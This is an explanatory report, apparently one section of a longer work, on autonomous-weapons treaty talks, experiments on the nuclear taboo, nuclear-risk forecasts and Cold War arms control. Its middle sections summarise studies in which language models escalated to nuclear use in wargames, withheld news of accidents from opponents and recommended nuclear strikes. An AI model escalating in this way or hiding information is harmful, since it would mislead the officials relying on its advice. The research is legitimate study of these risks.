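States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. A conference to review the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Halfway through the conference, 98 countries supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

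The conference ended with an agreement to continue talking for two years. Delegates started from a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which Løvold (2026) had described before the conference in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Friday night the protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". At about 3.30 on Saturday morning, delegates replaced the first with "elaborate" and dropped the second. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, confirms that the final text leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

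Russia did the most to weaken the text, blocking the agenda on the first day. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

The United States argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Washington went into the conference proposing five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow, but diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise.

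According to Bot Mutiny, China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. That may commit it to little. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that met several criteria, including that nobody could switch them off once launched, and few armies would want such weapons. Earlier in 2026, both China and the United States had declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since restraint could help a less scrupulous enemy.

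The great powers may be closer to agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that, according to the US delegation, President Xi Jinping and President Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. It also reports that many participants in separate UN discussions on military AI earlier in the year insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

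Supporters of a ban could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munitions treaty, told *The Guardian* that states can negotiate such agreements within 15 months. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

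## What crisis simulations with people and AI models show

Real nuclear crises are too rare and too secret to show what would make a leader more likely to use a nuclear weapon. Researchers therefore present invented crises to members of the public, officials and, more recently, AI models, changing one detail at a time and comparing the responses.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a nuclear taboo, an unwritten prohibition that leaders expect to suffer badly for breaking. Others see only a tradition, which a government could abandon more easily. A real taboo should restrain a great power even in a crisis where it thinks it could get away with a nuclear strike. Without a taboo, restraint depends on deterrence and military calculation.

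Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, surveyed Americans and found only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Support rose sharply when a nuclear weapon was more likely than a conventional one to destroy an important target. People who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, whereas a taboo is supposed to rule out nuclear use regardless of the consequences.

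Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran in which the United States would lose 20,000 soldiers before winning, unless it ended the war sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the numbers in this scenario for 2,957 American adults. The expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention any. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Support for the strike grew with the number of soldiers at risk, but there was significant support for killing 2 million civilians even to save 100 soldiers, which is 20,000 civilians for each soldier.

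The researchers then offered both strikes together. Some people who had rejected the smaller strike now accepted it, because it looked like a lesser evil next to the larger one. This could matter in a real crisis, because military planners usually give leaders a list of options. Support was also higher among people with punitive attitudes, such as approval of the death penalty. But the measure of these attitudes also included questions about guns, abortion and the border, and 68% of Republicans scored as highly punitive, compared with only 8% of Democrats. The scores may therefore partly reflect party loyalty.

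An article in Lawfare describes similar surveys in the United States and India, in which 37% to 54% of people supported nuclear use even by a foreign country.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls the evidence impressive but contested and argues that theoretical flaws limit what the evidence can explain about nuclear restraint. One difficulty is that a taboo could be strong among officials and weak among voters. A more important limitation for great powers is that none of the targets in the surveys that Lawfare describes had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran in the other scenario. The surveys suggest that voters might not stop a leader from striking a weak enemy, but they provide little evidence about a strike on a rival that could destroy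 the voters' own cities.

### Officials, experts and automated threats

Experiments on the public are often a fair guide to how officials would respond. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a review of 162 experimental effects measured in both groups. More than 98% were in the same direction for both, and almost 90% were of similar size. But other studies have found relatively large gaps between the public and officials on nuclear questions.

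Wargame players are more like the people who would advise a leader. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified records of games that American officials had played during the Cold War and found that the officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a more recent series with military officers, government officials and academics. Schwartz and Horowitz report that some groups in these games could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. This fits Fearon's point that an advantage from striking first can make war attractive, though most of the groups did not launch a nuclear attack.

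Schwartz and Horowitz tested one of Schelling's ideas, that a threat is easier to believe when the state making it gives up some control. A government could do this by letting a computer launch its weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated the launch decision with a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

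In the experiment's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. All participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat, which either Putin or an AI system would carry out.

In a survey of 800 members of the British public, explicit threats raised from 35% to 56% the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and lowered support for defying it from 54% to 45%. People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used less dramatic wording, the threat was again more believable when a computer would decide, but this had no statistically significant effect on willingness to defy Russia.

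The researchers also questioned 117 British members of Parliament, who reacted much less. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34% after the vague warning to about 39% after either explicit threat. They found the automated threat no more believable than the human one, but about 9 percentage points fewer of them supported defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. That 9-point difference is only about ten people in this sample. Rivals therefore have some incentive to automate their threats, but probably a small one.

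Explicit threats also made the British public more supportive of raising military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. A state that makes a successful threat in one crisis can therefore face a better-armed rival in the next.

### Twenty-one games between AI models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that began much of this work on AI models. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

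Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a longer game in which two models lead rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. That made 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could be different.
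3. Both actions took effect at once, so neither side could respond to the other until the next turn.
4. If an action was at a nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

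No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the only reason for the difference, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. In one, for example, the models were told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent.

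Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme but an accident turned it into all-out war. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none told them, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Soviet and American officers made the same kind of mistake in some real incidents, but they had no instructions suggesting that they explain themselves.

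### Nuclear threats or nuclear use?

Reports differ on what happened in 95% of these games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers in its headline to signalling, which includes alerts and threats, but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. His paper contains both figures.

The paper's table of nuclear thresholds shows that 41 of the 42 sides in the 21 two-sided games used nuclear signalling. Both sides therefore used it in 20 games, or 95%.

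The table also shows that 32 of the 42 sides reached the level of tactical use or higher. Those sides could come from 20 different games, so the second figure is possible if it counts every game in which at least one side got that far. However, two of the levels above tactical use are only threats to destroy cities, and Payne mentions three such threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, nuclear weapons were used in only 17 of the 21, or 81%. The 95% figure is therefore reliable for threats by both sides, but it is an upper limit for use by either.

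### Asking for advice on one decision

Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice instead of making them play a game. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country seeking advice, and asked eight models to respond to each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

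In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, but a model this inconsistent could still mislead those people, because an official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Human experts also disagree with one another, and the study included no human answers for comparison.

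The nuclear rate varied widely with the country seeking advice. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. Some of the variation may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war. But an American analyst who used these models to predict other countries' behaviour would tend to see every other nuclear power as readier to make nuclear threats than the United States. Jervis described the same tendency in people, who see their own weapons as defensive and their rival's as a threat.

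The models did not always choose arms control either. GLM, a Chinese model, declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%. This is partly because the questions offered only two options, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question affects the advice models give. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. The table shows how often two of the models recommended a strike, out of 30 attempts in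 each case.

| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English | Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

Two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese. The remaining five models launched in most attempts whatever the language. A poor translation cannot explain the whole effect, because Claude Sonnet, when given the English text, launched in 37% of attempts if told to reason in Japanese and 93% if told to reason in English.

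In Japanese, Claude's reasoning often referred to moral duty and civilian lives. Touchent suggests that the language carries associations from the atomic bombings, although Hiroshima almost never appeared in the reasoning. If so, these models may have something like the nuclear taboo, but one that depends on the language they are using. The experiment did not cover Russian or Chinese, which matter more for great-power rivalry.

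### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so differences between models can't explain the range of its results:

| Study | Task | What the rate counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory from a nuclear-armed rival | Games in which it reached tactical use or higher | 17% |
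| Payne, with a deadline | The same, within 12 to 20 turns | The same | 100% |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a rival without nuclear weapons | Attempts ending in a launch | 93–100% |

Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, while Jensen and colleagues' rates count single answers. In an average game of Payne's tournament, the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use, and at 5% per choice, 80% would. Payne's data imply that about 4% to 11% of all choices were at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, which is much closer to Jensen and colleagues' rates than the 95% figure for games.

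Differences between the tasks explain much of the remaining variation in results. In Touchent's contest, a launch guarantees victory without any penalty. In Payne's game, the opponent can strike back, but a side still gains territory by escalating further. Jensen and colleagues described a crisis and asked for a recommendation, with no points to win.

### Do the models only play to win?

Critics can fairly object that games like these reward aggression and that nobody dies in them. A model that made a concession in Payne's game would lose ground to an opponent that did not, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. A model's willingness to launch in a game is therefore poor evidence that it would recommend a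 real strike.

The objection is a good reason not to treat any of these rates as a forecast, but it does not explain the differences within each study, where the rules stayed the same. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in Payne's open-ended games even as it lost them. Claude Opus, working in English, never launched in Touchent's contest when the two sides were level, though a launch would have guaranteed victory. These models were evidently not just playing to win. A reward for winning also cannot explain why models recommended nuclear threats in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, which had no winner.

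The lack of real stakes matters more for conclusions about leaders than for conclusions about AI advisers. A president in a nuclear crisis would fear for his or her family and country, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962, but someone answering an online survey has no such fear. A language model doesn't either, and a real war would be no more frightening to it than a simulated one. Its advice might still change in a real war, because officials would give it different instructions and better information. Governments would have to test the exact system they planned to use, particularly as newer models have already replaced many of those in these studies.

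### What the experiments can say about rivalry

All these experiments start with a crisis or war already under way. They can help estimate how likely a crisis is to turn nuclear, but not how often rivals get into one. They also don't compare rivals with friendly states. In Payne's games, for example, each side always received a hostile description of the other's leader. A better test would give two states the same accident, once after years of cooperation and once after years of threats, and see whether they reacted differently.

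The closest thing to such a test is one of Payne's scenarios, in which allies are watching a dispute. He ran it with different pairs of models. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis escalated to threats to destroy cities. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But GPT-5.2 showed similar restraint against Claude and lost.

These results resemble the trust dilemma, in which holding back works only if both sides do it. Advocates of a settlement can point to the peaceful game between two copies of GPT-5.2, while defenders of deterrence can point to the game GPT-5.2 lost by holding back. Neither game is strong evidence, because each pair played this scenario only once or a few times and the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further.

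## What experts and forecasters expect

Crisis simulations can't show how often rivals get into a crisis. Forecasts are meant to cover the whole path from peace to nuclear war, and several groups have now estimated how likely such a war is.

### The 2024 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk, questioned 110 experts on nuclear policy. They also questioned 41 superforecasters, people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on the task. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, define a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years, and report these estimates of the chance of one by 2045:

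| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Annual risk at the median | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% | 22% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% | 39% |

The last two columns spread each median evenly over 21 years and assume the risk stays the same afterwards. A 0.05% annual risk of a catastrophe of the minimum size means about 5,000 expected deaths a year. Both professional medians are well below Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, though his figure also covers nuclear wars that kill fewer people.

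The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, with 1% being the median superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the estimates in that top quarter would mean at least a 62% chance over a century.

A later article version has the same medians. Alexander Sorg presented it at Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) seminar. All the answers date from March to August 2024, before New START expired.

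### Which rivals worry the experts

Participants also divided the probability of causing a future catastrophe among five pairs of adversaries, including Israel and Iran, and an "other" category. On average they spread it fairly evenly, with Russia and NATO the most likely cause. The table compares experts who chose to answer questions about a pair with those who did not.

| Pair | Median share, experts who chose the pair | Median share, other experts |
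|---|---|---|
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% |

Specialists' estimates differed from others' by a statistically significant amount only for Korea, so there is little evidence that specialists exaggerate the danger they study. The medians suggest that the two great-power pairs account for roughly 30% to 40% of the danger, although medians don't add up exactly. If so, ending great-power rivalry would leave more than half of the danger in place, unless better relations among the great powers also calmed the other conflicts. That is plausible in Korea, where the United States and China back opposite sides, but less so in Kashmir.

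### What six policies might achieve

Williams and colleagues asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the risk by itself. They told participants to ignore anything the policy might reveal about relations between the countries, such as the friendship a treaty might signal.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
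|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis-communication network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews, in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Shared assessment of AI in nuclear command, and a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
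| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

If the experts are right, the whole package would lower their median estimate of the risk over a century from 22% to about 11%, even while the rivalry continued. But they doubt that governments will adopt the measures. A network that would cut the risk by a quarter, but has a 15% chance of being adopted, lowers the expected risk by less than 4%. Some sceptics of the network noted that some states have left existing hotlines unused. Others objected that it would not address the causes of conflict.

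About one participant in eleven thought ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk by slowing American decisions and weakening deterrence. The median participant expected no effect from an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or from summits between adversaries.

Smaller groups of experts considered measures for particular rivals. Twenty-five assessed a successor to New START, and their median estimates were that it would cut the risk by 20% and had a 20% chance of happening. Ten assessed regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China, with median estimates of a 25% cut and a 45% chance. The 25% cut is hard to reconcile with the finding that summits make no difference, but it may mean little because only ten people were asked.

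The survey has a larger gap for anyone weighing the case for deterrence, because the policies it covers mostly restrain nuclear forces. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some experts think stronger arsenals would reduce the danger. Very few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and nobody estimated how the end of a rivalry would change the risk.

### Why experts and superforecasters differ

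The two groups held similar views on whether deterrence is robust, and those views did not reliably predict their forecasts. Their estimates for particular conflicts are more informative. The "multiplier" below is the factor by which a participant's forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise if the event happened.

| Event before 2030 | Experts' chance | Experts' multiplier | Superforecasters' chance | Superforecasters' multiplier |
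|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| US–China fighting kills over 500 in a year | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Russia–US fighting kills over 500 in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member kills over 500 in a year | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| India–Pakistan fighting kills over 500 in a year | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about the chance of an invasion of Taiwan but disagree about what would follow. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of catastrophe after an invasion of about 11% for experts and 2% for superforecasters. These figures are rough because only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters answered that question, but the pattern for US–China fighting is similar. A good part of the dispute is therefore about escalation. Superforecasters seem to share Waltz's expectation that leaders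 would stop in time, or at least before 10 million people had died.

Experts' and forecasters' habits of thinking probably also affect their estimates. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Experts know the near misses in detail, and some may have entered the field because they already thought the danger was high. However, experts with more years in the field did not give higher forecasts, so experience alone is a poor explanation.

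Superforecasters guessed the experts' median more accurately than the experts themselves did, so ignorance of expert opinion doesn't explain their lower figure either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed its forecasts much.

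Forecasters disagree more when they consider a specific crisis. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, held three workshops on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each scenario was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. The 36 participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each threshold to the next. The thresholds went from a hundred more deaths to a nuclear alert, then nuclear use in the region, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state.

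Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports extraordinary uncertainty in its results. Participants disagreed about which route escalation would take, how much the original crisis mattered and whether anyone could control events after the first nuclear use. Modest disagreements about each step can produce large differences in the final estimate. If a crisis has to pass five thresholds, someone who gives each a 50% chance gets an overall probability of about 3%, while someone who gives each 20% gets about 0.03%, roughly a hundred times lower.

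Most participants thought the first nuclear use would most likely be a test or demonstration, and that the United States probably would not respond with a nuclear weapon. The study counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as use, so a forecast of "nuclear use" in this sense should be far higher than a forecast of 10 million deaths.

### What track record exists

The evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes mostly from questions that events settled within one to six months, which are very different from the question of whether there will be a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines longer forecasts, which experts and non-experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did not beat generalists at predicting changes to borders, but they did at predicting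 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. That is a reason not to dismiss the experts, although forecasters can learn from far more cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons than of countries using them.

Older forecasts of nuclear use are hard to judge even years later. In 2005, 79 security specialists surveyed for Senator Richard Lugar gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but the median estimate also implied an 80% chance of that outcome. In 1997, a group of 11 experts put the chance of nuclear use in combat within 50 years at 29%, and that period runs until 2047.

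The present dispute will be just as hard to resolve. Someone who starts out thinking the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% are equally likely to be right should be only 51% confident in the superforecasters' figure if 2045 arrives without a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues included questions with deadlines in 2026 and 2030, which will give some earlier evidence, mainly about which group better predicts the events leading up to a war.

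Governments act on uncertain estimates of nuclear risk. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew from the city that November before any encirclement, so the estimate can't be checked. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records had given estimates ranging from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion for a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month.

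### Forecasts of great-power war

By September 2026, about 3,300 users of the forecasting website Metaculus had answered *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* Their combined forecast was 22%, down from 25% in June. To count, a war must cause more than 10 million deaths and involve countries with over 30% of the world's economic output or half its people.

Other questions cover war between particular pairs of countries. In November 2025, the forecast was 15% for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) and 13.5% for *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Metaculus-Partners and AlyssaStevens, 2021). These figures supersede the earlier values below.

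| Question | 2023 | January 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War Three before 2050 | 20% | – | 22% (September 2026) |
| US–China war before 2035 | 17% | 10% | 15% (November 2025) |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 20% | 9% | 13.5% (November 2025) |
| China–India war before 2035 | 19% | 15% | – |

The forecast for a third world war was also 22% in April 2022, two months into the war in Ukraine (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, 2022). Forecasters on such questions have little reason to be careful, since the site can't score them for decades. Some of the answers are inconsistent. A separate group of 60 users gave a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2050, the same as the figure for 2035, which implies no added risk in the 15 years between.

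For 80,000 Hours, Clare estimates a one-in-three chance of any war between great powers before 2050, and he considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable. He had earlier calculated a 45% chance of a major great-power war between 2023 and 2100, after lowering the historical rate to allow for the possibility that major wars have become rarer. At a constant annual risk, this implies about 19% by 2050, though the profile gives 22%. His higher one-in-three estimate is a judgement that also draws on current tensions and includes smaller wars.

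Forecasts of great-power war can depend heavily on how "great power" is defined. In 2020 a Metaculus user, Matthew_Barnett, asked *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, and counted any war between two of the world's ten largest military spenders. Metaculus ruled in April 2024 that such a war had already happened, probably because Ukraine's wartime budget had lifted it into the top ten, so its war with Russia qualified. A successor question uses population, economic output or a permanent UN Security Council seat instead, and 19 forecasters gave it a median date of 2045.

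The death threshold matters as much. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 44.5% chance that a clash between American and Chinese forces would kill 100 or more people before 2050, about three times the figure for a US–China war. Surveys that report the share of people who expect a war are hard to compare with such forecasts. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* quotes an Atlantic Council finding from February 2025 that 40% of respondents expected a world war within a decade. Their average probability for such a war could be higher or lower than 40%.

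### From great-power war to nuclear catastrophe

Clare's one in three and the experts' 5% can both be right because they measure different events. A great-power war might stay conventional, or involve a few nuclear weapons and kill fewer than 10 million people. A war between India and Pakistan could be a nuclear catastrophe but would not be a great-power war by most definitions. The two forecast periods also end five years apart.

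Forecasters expect most great-power wars to stay non-nuclear. On Metaculus, 31 people put the chance that the next one would be nuclear at 23%, though the site later annulled the question. Another 28 users put the chance of nuclear conflict among the United States, China and Taiwan by 2035 at 1.5%, a tenth of the chance forecast for a US–China war by then.

When converted to annual rates, the groups' forecasts for conventional war are fairly close. Superforecasters put the risk of US–Russian fighting at about 0.3% a year, Metaculus users at 0.6% and experts at 0.9%, even though the death thresholds differ. Different definitions can't explain every gap, however. Metaculus users give about a 1% annual chance of a world war that kills more than 10 million people, while superforecasters give a 0.05% annual chance of nuclear weapons killing that many. If both numbers were right, about 95% of such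 world wars would reach that toll without nuclear weapons doing most of the killing, which is less likely than one group being badly wrong.

Estimates of existential risk are even harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, nuclear experts put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. But he also guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. He put the total risk at one in six, so that tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, of which nuclear war could account for at most about 0.1. Nearly all the rest would have to come from dangers he rated much higher, chiefly AI and engineered pandemics, which a great-power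 war or the fear of one could make worse.

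## What past agreements between rivals achieved

The experts in the 2024 survey thought measures such as a crisis-communication network could make nuclear catastrophe less likely even while the rivalries continued. Great powers have been making agreements to control their rivalries since 1815, and the history of those agreements is a check on that opinion.

### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon's France in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to meet regularly to discuss their common interests. They admitted France three years later. Under this arrangement, the Concert of Europe, each power was to seek the others' consent before changing the borders drawn in 1815. There were no inspectors, but armies were hard to hide. When a dispute threatened to spread, the powers' ambassadors held conferences.

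In 1830 the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king. France could have gained a client state on its border, and the other powers might have fought to prevent that. Instead the French king turned down the Belgian throne on his son's behalf, and a conference in London recognised Belgium as independent and neutral. The great powers did not always accept revolutions by smaller peoples. Austrian troops crushed one in Naples in 1821, and French troops crushed another in Spain in 1823.

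The great powers went almost 39 years without fighting one another. This could have been luck. The chance of a gap that long is 46% at Clare's historical rate of two great-power wars a century, but below 0.5% at the much higher rate that Pinker's count implies. Scholars also disagree about the Concert's role. In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder argued that statesmen had learned from a generation of war to accept limits on their own power. In *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997), the political scientist Korina Kagan studied the powers' quarrels over the Ottoman Empire and found that the Concert barely restrained them. Belgium fits Schroeder's account better, although France also knew that it might have to face the other four powers alone.

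Charles Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) treats the Concert of Europe as a real but temporary escape from rivalry. Kupchan traces its collapse to the revolutions of 1848, which brought new leaders to power, including Louis-Napoleon of France, who wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854.

### From the hotline to SALT

Washington and Moscow made these main agreements during and after the Cold War:

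| Agreement | What it did | How the parties checked it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Linked the two governments directly | Regular test messages | Later upgraded |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each country's own detectors | Still in force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Set rules for ships and aircraft that meet | Annual meetings of the two navies | Outlasted the Soviet Union |
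| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Allowed each side two missile-defence sites, later one | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977; both sides still kept to it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Capped missiles and bombers | Satellites | Never ratified; US dropped the limits in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | US withdrew in 2019 |
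| START, 1991 | Capped strategic warheads at 6,000 each | Inspectors and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each | Inspectors until 2020, data until 2023 | Expired in 2026 |

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a response to slow communication during the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he had sent were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flight for an American attack on Egypt.

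The test ban reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the growth of arsenals, because it still allowed underground tests (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). Kennedy had wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, and Khrushchev had offered three. The two governments settled for banning the tests each could detect from a distance.

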